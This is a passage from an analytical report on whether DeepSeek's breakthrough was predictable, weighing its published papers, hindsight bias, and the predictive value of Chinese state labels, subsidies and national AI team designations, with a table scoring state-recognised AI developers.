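DeepSeek's own output passes the three tests more easily, since all of it concerned AI and DeepSeek published it before R1.

In January 2024 DeepSeek described its version of a "mixture of experts" model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, and a routing step sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. This lets the model be very large without using all of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's later V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion per token.

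The February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced a form of reinforcement learning that needed less computing power. The standard method at the time trained a second model to estimate how well an answer was going. DeepSeek instead had its model write a group of answers to the same question, scored them, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. R1, released eleven months later, used this method. The paper showed that DeepSeek was working on the kind of training R1 would need, though it did not reveal that R1 was coming.

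V2 followed in May 2024 and added multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model keeps in memory about the text it has already processed. DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5 per cent less to train than its previous large model and needed 93.3 per cent less of this memory. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan, about 14 cents, for a million tokens of input. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their prices the same month. According to Geopolitechs, DeepSeek's low costs earned it the nickname "the Pinduoduo of AI", after a Chinese discount retailer.

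Engineers outside DeepSeek could check whether V2 was cheap to operate, because the company had published the model's parameters and explained its design. The low price alone was not enough evidence, since a company with a rich parent can sell at a loss. Outsiders had no comparable way to check what an official label meant.

The most specific warning came on 20 November 2024, when DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model called R1-Lite. DeepSeek claimed results on hard mathematics problems similar to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out ten weeks earlier. Anyone who tried the preview knew two months in advance that DeepSeek could build a reasoning model and roughly how good it was.

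DeepSeek's technical report on V3, according to Exovera, put the full training run at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report was public from 26 December, but Nvidia's record fall came a month later. By then DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief. Much of investors' shock came from sudden attention to a figure that specialists had already seen.

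### What early watchers noticed

Some people outside China singled out DeepSeek before January 2025, most of them because of its technical work. In July 2024 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr published an interview with Liang that also collected foreign reactions to V2. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, had concluded that DeepSeek employed some "inscrutable wizards". He expected Chinese models to become as hard to ignore as Chinese drones and electric cars.

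Clark's remark concerns talent, which is an ecosystem indicator, but he inferred that talent from the model. He would have learned less from a list of employees and their degrees, because DeepSeek mostly hired recent graduates of Chinese universities, who had short records, and avoided experienced engineers.

In late November 2024, a week after the R1-Lite preview, ChinaTalk published a translation of the Liang interview and called DeepSeek the Chinese laboratory to watch. It cited both the preview's benchmark results and High-Flyer's money and chips. Ecosystem indicators such as money and chips may have been most useful in the DeepSeek case after a model had drawn attention to the company. They helped explain why the result was probably not a fluke and why more might follow.

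Even well-informed observers underestimated DeepSeek. According to Geopolitechs, OpenAI suggested in December 2024 that DeepSeek was about six months behind it in research. On the ECI, R1 was about one month behind. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, but senior officials still said they were surprised the following January.

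These early notices also have a selection problem. People remember Clark's praise of DeepSeek because DeepSeek succeeded. He and others wrote about many other promising models that year, and a fair test of their foresight would include the models whose makers never surprised anyone. Still, the notices date from before the event, which gives them an advantage over anything written in February 2025.

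### Three accounts of what was visible

Jamestown, The Cipher Brief and the Hoover essay by Riekhof and Lin all conclude that signs of DeepSeek's rise were available. They disagree about which signs, so each account implies a different watch list.

Jamestown emphasises the network around DeepSeek, gives particular weight to Beijing, and repeats an unconfirmed claim that the company's Beijing office was its true headquarters. The Cipher Brief also mentions that office, but its method for finding DeepSeek begins with Hangzhou and the city's computing vouchers, though it doesn't claim that DeepSeek ever received one. If the core research took place in Beijing, an analyst who followed Hangzhou's policy would have found the right company for the wrong reason. An analyst who accepts both accounts has to watch two of China's largest technology centres, which narrows the search much less than either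 account suggests.

Riekhof and Lin say the signs were in academic papers, patents and international commercial activity. They blame the surprise on officials who rarely talked to researchers in universities and industry. Publication dates support their claim about papers, since DeepSeek had published the main ideas behind V3 and part of the method behind R1 by May 2024. Their own citations are weaker evidence because they come from people who already knew about R1. Riekhof and Lin cite a discussion among Stanford faculty from 13 February 2025 to show that most researchers were not shocked, and an article from March 2025 for the visible indicators.

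Patents are the most doubtful part of this account. Lu, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *知识产权视角下DeepSeek与OpenAI的技术、产业策略对比分析*, found that DeepSeek protects its work with patents and trade secrets. Outsiders can't monitor trade secrets, and China normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing unless the applicant asks for earlier publication. An application filed when DeepSeek registered in Hangzhou in July 2023 would by default have appeared in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. High-Flyer's older patents could have appeared sooner, but an analyst would have had to guess that a trading firm's inventions mattered for language models.

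Riekhof and Lin add that, apart from any missing information, observers assumed Chinese developers would be held back because American export controls denied them the best chips. DeepSeek responded by tailoring its software to the chips it had, a decades-old technique that had gone out of fashion as computing power got cheaper. An official who believed that better hardware always wins could have read every DeepSeek paper and still expected the company to fall behind. For the same reason, a tally of money and chips might have made DeepSeek look less dangerous.

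The Cipher Brief reaches a conclusion close to Hoover's. It complains that American intelligence officers face onerous procedures before they can contact people in the US technology industry, because the rules treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. If the people who understood V2 were at SemiAnalysis and the AI laboratories, easier access to them would probably have helped more than better coverage of Hangzhou's subsidies.

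### Hindsight, signals and noise

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some groups of readers how the war had ended, but gave each group a different ending. He then asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been, based on the passage. Readers tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They also judged the facts that fitted this ending to be more relevant.

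Hindsight makes some facts seem more relevant than they did before the event, which is a particular problem for reconstructions. An office on Academy of Sciences South Road seems like a minor detail about a small company until the company shakes the stock market, and then the analyst gives it too much importance. Checking the record does not remove this bias, because the fact and its date are correct.

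Roberta Wohlstetter described a related problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her history of American intelligence before the Japanese attack of December 1941. She called evidence of a particular danger a "signal" and the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it "noise". By this definition, a signal can concern a company's surroundings as well as its technical output. American codebreakers had intercepted a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, divided by area. After the attack, the request looked like preparation for a bombing raid. But Japan had also been collecting reports on ships at other ports, including Manila and Panama, and other evidence suggested that it would strike in Southeast Asia or against the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but failed to anticipate the attack because they could not distinguish them from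 the noise.

Her distinction means that an analyst reconstructing the DeepSeek case has to recover both the signal and the noise, which here is the other companies that looked promising at the time. The newsletter Geopolitechs preserves some of this noise in a comment written around R1's release. It called a new model from MiniMax underestimated, credited Zhipu with progress, and expected one or two more Chinese teams to produce their own version of o1 soon, so even then a knowledgeable reader had several candidates for the next surprise.

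Riekhof and Lin recall that in 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The signs were convincing because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had deceived inspectors and was still obstructing them. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme. If they had found one, a later review could have presented the same signs as clear warnings. A study of only the surprises that happened will miss false alarms like this one.

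### What one successful case can establish

The DeepSeek case alone is enough to refute the belief that a Chinese developer under export controls could not get close to o1. It can also show that an indicator isn't necessary. DeepSeek had no experienced team recruited from abroad and no confirmed tie to the state's main research academy, so analysts should not drop a company from a watch list just because it lacks them.

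The DeepSeek case cannot show how well an indicator works, because a likelihood ratio also depends on how often the indicator appears among companies that never surprised anyone, and a review of DeepSeek includes no such companies. DeepSeek also isn't a fair sample of the companies that did surprise people, because the indicators were chosen after looking at DeepSeek and so were certain to be present there.

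An analyst with enough facts to choose from can also find signs of promise in almost any company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst checks a company for 20 signs, and that a quarter of ordinary companies have each one. If the signs are independent, an ordinary company will have five on average, and about nine in ten will have at least three. Whichever company succeeded, the analyst could probably write an article about three or more signs that everyone had missed.

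If R1 had been mediocre, the same reviewer could have explained the failure by noting that DeepSeek was a hedge fund's side project, had very few insured employees, preferred inexperienced staff and was short of advanced chips. These facts were as public as the designations, so a reconstruction that leaves them out overstates how clearly the evidence pointed to success.

Defenders of such reviews can reply that this asks too much, because a review of a single surprise is a way to form hypotheses and decide where to look, not a measurement. Riekhof and Lin recommend "lessons-learned" exercises on these grounds and note that American intelligence agencies used them to improve their training and methods after the September 2001 attacks and the search for weapons in Iraq. They also acknowledge that the hard part is finding the developments that matter in the data.

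This reply is reasonable, but it suits some of the hypotheses better than others. The advice to read a laboratory's papers and try its models has some support, because some people did so in 2024 and noticed DeepSeek. Jamestown's prediction about the next company has no such support from the DeepSeek case, because nobody is known to have picked out DeepSeek in advance from its labels or its seat on the data standard. An analyst can still test the prediction, because the government publishes the names of other companies with the same labels, and the analyst can check what became of them.

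## State labels: how many firms hold them and how those firms perform

Many other firms held the same official labels as High-Flyer, according to figures in a Jamestown Foundation footnote. In Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, 8,463 companies received high-tech enterprise certification in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023. Hangzhou's label for innovative smaller firms went to 1,273 firms besides High-Flyer's technology company.

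If one of the 13,191 firms certified in 2023 went on to produce a sudden jump in AI capability, the success rate is 0.008 per cent. An analyst who had issued a warning about every one of them would have raised 13,190 false alarms. The Hangzhou label's success rate is about ten times higher, at 1 in 1,274 or 0.08 per cent, but warning about every firm that holds it would still have raised 1,273 false alarms.

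Even these rates are probably too high. Jamestown's wording suggests that its figures cover only the firms certified in a given year, so firms certified in 2021 and 2022 would also have held the label in 2023. The rates also count DeepSeek's success as High-Flyer's.

Defenders of the label can fairly reply that most of these firms have nothing to do with AI, and that an analyst looking for the next DeepSeek would exclude them first. Jamestown's footnote also doesn't count the firms without the label, which are needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The label should be tested on a narrower list of AI firms.

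### A common label and a rare one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 companies develop large AI models and exactly one will surprise the world next year. Without any indicators, each company has a 1 in 50 chance, or 2 per cent, of being that one. If 45 of them hold a state label, including the one that will surprise, the label rules out only five companies. Each holder's chance rises to 1 in 45, or 2.2 per cent.

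Bayes' rule, the calculation used in the tornado example, gives the same answer. The odds start at 1 to 49. The one company that will surprise has the label, and so do 44 of the other 49, or 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.90, or about 1.1. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 44, or 1 chance in 45.

A rarer mark can be much more informative. Suppose that only 5 of the 50 developers own a very large cluster of AI chips, again including the one that will surprise. Each owner then has a 1 in 5 chance of being that developer. Only 4 of the other 49 developers, or about 8 per cent, have a cluster, so the likelihood ratio is about 12. Four of the analyst's five warnings would still be false alarms, but a government could study five companies closely.

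Both examples assume that the company that produces the surprise will have the mark, which nobody can know in advance. If the chance that it will be one of the five cluster owners is only 50 per cent, each owner's chance falls to 10 per cent and the likelihood ratio to about 5. A mark's rarity alone also does not help to predict success. Five developers with offices on the same street are no more likely to succeed than any other five if the street has no bearing on their work.

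### Indicators that overlap

Jamestown's case for DeepSeek combines several indicators, but several common labels together are still weak evidence, even when they are independent. A developer with ten independent labels, each as common as the one in the example, would have a chance of just under 6 per cent.

Often, however, one indicator leads to another. Suppose that a state fund invested in five developers and that each of them spent the money on a chip cluster. The investment and the cluster each have a likelihood ratio of about 12. An analyst who multiplied the two would get a ratio of about 150 and conclude that each developer had a 75 per cent chance of producing the surprise. That is impossible, because there are five developers and only one surprise. Each developer's chance is still 1 in 5, because the same five companies have both the investment and the cluster.

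To combine indicators correctly, an analyst must estimate how much state investment adds once the cluster is known. Suppose that four of the five cluster owners have state investment, including the one that will surprise. Three of the four other owners also have it, so its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.75, or about 1.3. Knowing that a cluster owner has state investment therefore raises its chance of surprising from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4.

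The high-tech enterprise label overlaps with other indicators because a firm has to employ researchers and spend money on research to get it. The label then brings tax breaks and help with recruitment. An analyst who treats the label, the research staff and the research budget as three separate reasons for confidence is counting some of the same evidence more than once.

### How a firm earns the high-tech label

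Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the label using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Certified firms paid income tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard 25. To qualify, a firm had to spend at least 6 per cent of its sales on research and development if those sales were below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4 per cent if they were up to 200 million, and 3 per cent if they were higher. At least 60 per cent of its sales had to come from high-tech products, 30 per cent of its staff needed college degrees, and 10 per cent had to work in research.

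None of these criteria measures how good the research is. Chen and colleagues add that firms could easily influence which of their products counted as high-tech, and that tax officials had trouble checking who worked for a firm. An AI laboratory that spends most of its money on research and hires mostly graduates should easily meet these criteria, but so would many firms with no prospect of building a leading model. The label is therefore probably common among AI developers, more like the invented mark that 45 out of 50 hold than the one that 5 hold.

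The programme gave firms a strong reason to reach the threshold and little reason to go beyond it. An imaginary firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million would pay 7.5 million in tax if it spent 8.7 million on research, or 2.9 per cent of sales. If it spent another 0.3 million, it would reach the 3 per cent threshold and its tax would fall to about 4.5 million.

Firms responded to this incentive. In tax records for 2011, unusually many small firms reported research spending of almost exactly 6 per cent of sales, while medium-sized firms clustered at 4 per cent and large firms at 3 per cent. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates without needing the label, and they did not cluster at any threshold. After a reform ended that privilege, they clustered at 3 per cent too. Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme raised reported research spending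 in 2011 by 25 per cent among large firms in the range it affected, 17 per cent among medium-sized ones and 10 per cent among small ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that some of this increase came from firms relabelling ordinary expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules count research spending as an administrative expense, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. At each threshold, other administrative expenses drop abruptly. For large firms, the drop equals 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Using a model, Chen and colleagues estimate that the relabelled share averages 24.2 per cent, ranging from about 4 per cent for firms near the bottom of the distribution to 42 per cent for those near the top.

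A more innocent explanation for the drop is that the tax cut may have led firms to keep better accounts of research they were already doing, or to move real resources out of administration. Chen and colleagues repeated their estimates assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and the main results hardly changed. A larger share could be genuine, but firms would then have had to make these improvements just as they reached the threshold for a tax cut.

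The label still carries some information, since firms that joined the programme were on average 13.5 per cent more productive than firms in the same range that stayed out. Real research spending rose by about 16 per cent at the median participating firm. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling research spending raises productivity by 9 per cent, so this increase would have made the median firm a little over 1 per cent more productive.

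A missing label is weaker evidence than it might seem, because at least half of the large firms that could have obtained the label by raising their research spending did not do so. Among firms with the label, a large company that spends 3 per cent of its sales on research holds the same certificate as one that spends 30 per cent. An analyst who can find a firm's actual research spending, and makes some allowance for relabelling, does not need the certificate.

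### Where Chinese subsidies go

The high-tech label follows published rules, which limit officials' ability to favour particular firms. Officials have more discretion over cash subsidies, so these could show whether the state knows which firms are promising. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, examined the subsidies that companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen have had to disclose since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018.

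Branstetter and colleagues estimated each company's productivity, meaning how much it sold compared with what its workforce, capital and purchased inputs would predict for its industry. They then asked whether productive companies received larger subsidies the following year, and whether subsidies led to higher productivity later.

Larger and more profitable companies received more subsidies, but among companies of similar size and profit, the less productive ones received more. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the research, *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, names size as the most important factor. Recipients' productivity afterwards grew slightly more slowly. When Branstetter and colleagues sorted the subsidies by stated purpose, they found that those for research and innovation did not go disproportionately to more or less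 productive companies and had no statistically significant effect on later productivity or research spending.

The application process may explain part of this. Consultants and managers in three eastern Chinese cities told the researchers that companies increasingly rely on agents who find suitable subsidy programmes, prepare the paperwork and take a percentage if the application succeeds. A subsidy can therefore indicate little more than the skill of the agent a company hired. Some managers may barely know which programmes their company benefits from.

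The study has several limits, which its authors acknowledge. Its results are correlations, and subsidies could look harmful only because officials give them to companies already in decline. It covers cash but not tax cuts, cheap loans or state investment. It also covers only listed companies, which excludes private laboratories such as DeepSeek.

Productivity may also be the wrong measure of success. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies made Chinese firms in high-technology industries more innovative but hurt their economic performance. A government that wants breakthroughs might accept that tradeoff, and an analyst trying to predict them would care more about the innovation.

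Branstetter and colleagues describe conflicting studies of Innofund, a Chinese state fund for small and medium-sized technology firms. Guo, Guo and Jiang compared recipients with similar firms that had received nothing. They found that the fund tended to support more productive firms, which then improved further. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants on either side of the cut-off for a grant. They found that a grant did not improve a firm's survival, patenting or chances of raising venture capital.

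Both results could be correct. A comparison of similar firms can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. If Innofund's officials noticed promise that the data do not record, the firms they chose would have done better than their matches even if the money had no effect. That would support using state recognition as an indicator, because it would mean officials can identify strong firms. But the unrecorded advantage might be political connections. Branstetter and colleagues cite research showing that innovation subsidies in China go disproportionately to well-connected firms, whose patents do not improve as a result.

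### American firms just above and below the cut-off

Small Business Innovation Research grants from the US Department of Energy allow a more direct test of officials' judgement, because the department ranks its applicants. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) analysed the confidential rankings from two of the department's offices.

Each competition covered a narrow topic, such as solar-powered desalination. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and officials then ranked them by scientific strength, cost-effectiveness and commercial potential. A separate office decided how many to fund, and the officials ranked the proposals without knowing that number. In slides for the National Academies, Howell counts 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013, averaging 10.6 applicants and 1.7 awards each.

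If a competition has two awards, the applicant in second place gets a grant and the one in third place does not, though officials may have rated them almost equally. Comparing such pairs across hundreds of competitions comes close to an experiment in which chance decides who wins. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Howell found that a first-stage grant, worth up to $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), her report for the department, estimates that the grant increased firms' employment by about 19 per cent and their revenue by 15 per cent. The grant also led firms to obtain more patents, especially young firms, but this benefit shrank by about 20 per cent with each grant a firm had already won.

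The money clearly helped, but investors might also have treated the award as a certificate of quality. Howell (2014) tested this in an early version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, by checking whether a firm's rank predicted its success after accounting for the grant. If officials could recognise the best firms, first-place winners should have done better than second-place winners, and narrow losers better than those at the bottom. Howell found no such pattern and called the ranks "uninformative about outcomes".

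She thinks firms more likely used the money to build and test prototypes, which investors could then judge for themselves, though she does not rule out that the award impressed some investors. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed that the grant did not certify quality.

The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well, even though the officials had read the proposals and the expert reviews. An outside analyst knows only which firms won, so this result casts doubt on using a list of award winners to predict success.

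A list of winners can also omit some of the best firms because they never applied. First-stage winners could compete for a second grant of about $1 million, but almost 40 per cent did not apply. A disproportionate number of those that did not apply had already raised venture capital, according to Howell's NBER research summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. The rules for the second grant excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors. An analyst who treated the larger grant as the stronger sign of quality would have overlooked many venture-backed firms.

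### Helping a firm and recognising a good one

State support can help firms even if the state's choices do not reveal which firms are good. The Washington think tank ITIF (2017) combined the two ideas in its summary of Howell's study, attributing the extra venture capital partly to the proof-of-concept work that the grant pays for and partly to the winning project having passed peer review. Howell's evidence supports the proof-of-concept explanation, but her test of the rankings does not support the peer-review one.

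The question remains open for some programmes. Santoleri et al., who also study research grants, warn that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of being chosen, and that direct causal evidence on the value of being chosen is lacking. Howell studied two offices of one American department, and officials elsewhere may be better judges.

An award can also help predict success even if the officials know nothing about the applicants. If a ministry gave out grants by lottery, some winners would achieve more because they had more money. Howell's figures give a rough idea of how useful such an award might be for prediction. If a grant raises any applicant's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, then about 11 per cent of all applicants will get it, and the grant has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. This is higher than the invented label's 1.1, but it would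 raise a 2 per cent chance to only about 3.5 per cent.

If an award matters because of the money, analysts should look at the amount and give equal weight to the same amount from a parent company or private investor.

The high-tech label may be worth little financially to a young AI laboratory. Its main benefit in the study by Chen and colleagues is a lower tax rate on profits, which saves nothing for a laboratory that makes no profit. The tax cut could help a profitable parent company pay for research, but an analyst would then learn more from the parent's spending than from the label.

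There is also little evidence that the state judges firms well. Chen and colleagues found that firms with the high-tech label are more productive, but in their model this gap arises largely because firms decide for themselves whether the programme is worth joining, and officials only check that applicants meet the criteria. The label may therefore reflect how a firm assesses its own prospects without showing that the state has special insight into them.

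A successful programme can also benefit firms it did not choose. Cohen et al. (2026) draw on recent reviews of the American small-business programmes and report that Energy Department projects can stimulate complementary innovation at other companies. An analyst who watched only the recipients could therefore miss the firm that eventually succeeded, even if the government was right to invest in the field.

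### From average firms to one extreme success

These studies measure ordinary outcomes such as patents, revenue and productivity, whereas a release like R1 is an extreme outcome. Howell's rankings cover about 4,500 firms, so if one small firm in 5,000 achieves something extraordinary, her data would contain roughly one such case. Even if the officials were excellent at recognising such firms, one case would be too few to show it. Her results are therefore good evidence that the rankings did not predict moderate success, but weak evidence about whether they could predict extreme success.

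A small advantage in average productivity can matter more among the most productive firms. The 13.5 per cent productivity gap that Chen and colleagues found is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose productivity follows a bell curve of the same width among labelled and unlabelled firms, but the labelled firms' average is higher by this amount. A labelled firm would then be only 1.2 times as likely as an unlabelled one to beat the unlabelled average, but about 2.6 times as likely to reach a level that only 1 in 10,000 unlabelled firms reach.

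This advantage depends heavily on the assumption that both curves are equally wide. If labelled firms vary 10 per cent less than other firms, perhaps because the programme attracts conventional companies, the ratio at the extreme falls from 2.6 to about 0.6. A labelled firm would then be less likely than an unlabelled one to achieve an extraordinary result, even though labelled firms perform better on average. An analyst cannot determine which case applies from studies that report only average differences.

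Anthony Howell finds that his results for China do not support an argument sometimes made for industrial policy, that a few spectacular successes can justify many wasted subsidies. If that argument were right, poor average results would not count against the state's choices. However, Howell's method also relies on typical firms, so it could miss a very rare winner.

Sabrina Howell's summary gives another reason to doubt that modest state support produces extreme successes. She and her colleagues studied American tax credits for angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. The credits increased the number of investments by about 18 per cent but did not lead to more new high-tech firms or more jobs. The extra money went to relatively slow-growing companies. One investor told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." Investors looking for a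 rare, enormous success paid little attention to the credits because they were tiny compared with the gains they hoped for.

The studies also cover other industries and an earlier period. The Chinese tax records end in 2011 and the subsidy data in 2018, before companies began to compete over large language models. The firms Howell studied worked on energy technology, and a $150,000 grant would have covered less than 3 per cent of the computing cost that DeepSeek reported for V3. A much larger award might help an AI developer more than these grants helped energy firms.

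Officials also tend to reward what they already know about, so they can miss unexpected entrants. Branstetter and colleagues found that subsidies favour large companies, and an unexpected entrant is often small. For years, the US Air Force ran competitions that asked small firms to solve narrowly defined problems, such as finding a substitute for silver paint on aircraft. According to Howell's summary, winning one had no measurable effect on a firm's patents, its venture funding or the military's use of its technology.

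After 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. Winning one improved all three outcomes. These competitions attracted more firms that resembled start-ups and had never worked for the military. Howell thinks they succeeded partly because firms could point out opportunities the government had not noticed. An analyst looking for an unexpected entrant might therefore learn more from awards in open competitions than from labels with fixed criteria, provided the awards are rare.

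## AI developers followed forward from the moment of state recognition

Most firms in the studies of labels and grants never trained a language model. A smaller but more direct test follows AI developers forward from the date a government singled them out and looks at what they released next. The reconstructions of DeepSeek worked backward from a known success to signs that might have predicted it.

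### Scoring the cases

Any scoring rule is partly arbitrary, and the one used here is fairly generous. A recognition counts as a hit if, within two years, the developer makes a frontier jump or releases a general model that at most two other companies can beat. R1 met the second condition in January 2025, when only OpenAI had a better model, and Kimi K3 met it in July 2026, when only OpenAI and Anthropic did. If two years pass with neither, the recognition was a false alarm, and until then the case is undecided. Two of the laboratories had government backing from the start, so their two years begin with the release of the model that made them famous.

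Many of the recent scores come from the Artificial Analysis index (AA in the table), and the company often changes the tests. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) gave that model 55 points on 8 June. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave it 44 points on a revised version of the index. Scores can therefore be compared only within the same version, and the table includes the leader's score for comparison.

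| Developer | Recognition | Standing at that date | Later results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek | "National AI team", November 2017 | Established leaders in their fields | No general model near the frontier by November 2019 | Four false alarms |
| SenseTime | Joined the team in 2018 | Established leader in computer vision | None by the end of 2020 | False alarm |
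| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed; WuDao 2.0, June 2021 | Had announced the largest model of its day | None by June 2023 | False alarm |
| Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | State-backed; Falcon-40B, May 2023 | Led a ranking of open models | None by May 2025 | False alarm |
| DeepSeek | Premier, January 2025; Xi, February 2025 | Second on the ECI | V4 Pro, April 2026: 12.5 ECI points behind the record | Undecided until February 2027 |
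| Xiaomi | Xi, February 2025 | Phone and car maker with no leading model | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, June 2026: AA 54, leader 61 | Undecided until February 2027 |
| Zhipu | City investment, March 2025 | Established model developer | GLM-5.3, October 2026: AA 32, leader 58 | Undecided until March 2027 |
| LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | South Korean contest, August 2025 | Well behind the frontier | August 2026: AA 31, 35 and 37, leader 63 | Undecided until August 2027 |
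| MiniMax | Premier, January 2026 | Had led open-weight models in October 2025 | M3, June 2026: AA 55, leader 61. M4, December 2026: 15th of 45 on another index | Undecided until January 2028 |
| Motif | Joined the South Korean contest, February 2026 | Start-up | August 2026: AA 47, leader 63 | Undecided until February 2028 |
| Moonshot | No premier's symposium by January 2026 | 6.9 ECI points behind the record, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026: 5.2 points behind, two companies ahead | Surprise without this recognition |

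Seven of these recognitions are old enough to score, and all seven were false alarms. But the sample is small, and even if each recognised developer had a 35 per cent chance of a hit, all seven would be false alarms about one time in twenty. The cases are also not independent, because one ministry chose four of the companies on the same day.

### The national AI team

China's Ministry of Science and Technology named its first AI champions at a meeting on 15 November 2017, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. The press soon called the companies the "national AI team". DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists a speciality for each: autonomous driving for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and by August 2019 the team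 had 15 members.

If officials have inside knowledge, it should show here, because companies had to apply and experts working for the ministry judged their technology and likely results. But the experts chose companies that already led their fields, and DigiChina thinks similar platforms would probably have appeared without central planning. The experts also could not have chosen DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, which did not exist yet.

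The benefits mainly helped with applications. Baidu got places to test its cars, Alibaba got access to city infrastructure, and Tencent got public medical data. iFlytek worked with the courts, and SenseTime worked with surveillance systems. A general language model needs huge amounts of text and computing power, which access to traffic systems or retina scans does not provide.

Over the next two years, the most influential general language models came from Google and OpenAI. Chinese companies had two narrow leads on single tests, too little to count as a frontier jump, though a lenient scorer might include them. In January 2018, an Alibaba system slightly exceeded the human score on a reading test from Stanford, at almost the same time as a Microsoft system. Baidu led GLUE, a test of English comprehension, in December 2019, one month after its two-year period ended.

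The ministry picked some companies for driving or medical imaging, and they may have been good choices in those fields. Judging them on language models may therefore seem unfair. But if the designation reflects strength in an existing application, an analyst looking for the next R1 needs different information.

Alibaba eventually became one of the strongest model developers in China. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the index from 7 June, ranks its Qwen3.7 Max sixth in the world, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Tencent's Hy4 model won a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Alibaba could count as a hit if there were no time limit, but its designation came more than eight years before Qwen3.7 Max, which is too early to help anyone prepare.

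SenseTime contributed to a later success through its former employees, some of whom founded MiniMax in 2021, as The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* mentions. The ministry had identified a company with capable people, but an analyst watching SenseTime's own releases would have missed their move to MiniMax.

### WuDao and Falcon

China's science ministry and the city of Beijing helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research laboratory, in 2018. In June 2021 the academy announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The announcement looked like evidence that a state-backed laboratory had taken the lead.

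WuDao's size was misleading because it was a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's later ones, and used only some of its parameters for each token, whereas GPT-3 used all of them. The academy claimed record results on several benchmarks, but no score exists that would place WuDao on the same scale as later models. In the following two years OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the academy released nothing comparable. People who worked on WuDao founded Zhipu and Moonshot, so the project was a better sign of where Chinese talent was than of which organisation would succeed.

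The United Arab Emirates is a similar case. In May 2023 the government-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B, which topped a ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. A larger version that September narrowly beat Meta's best open model. The institute surprised people who followed open models, but its larger model was well behind GPT-4 and not close to the frontier.

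No Emirati model seems to have done so since. In August 2026, South Korea's science ministry said that a Korean model with an AA score of 47 was the best from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). If the ministry is right, every Emirati model on the index was at least 16 points behind the leader.

### South Korea's model competition

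The Korean model with 47 points was Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies. The ministry had just eliminated it from the national competition.

The competition is meant to produce Korean models that can rival American and Chinese ones. The ministry selected five teams in 2025, dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and then admitted Motif to fill a vacant place. In August it assessed the four teams and eliminated Motif. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the remaining teams' AA scores as 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Motif's score was 10 points higher than Upstage's.

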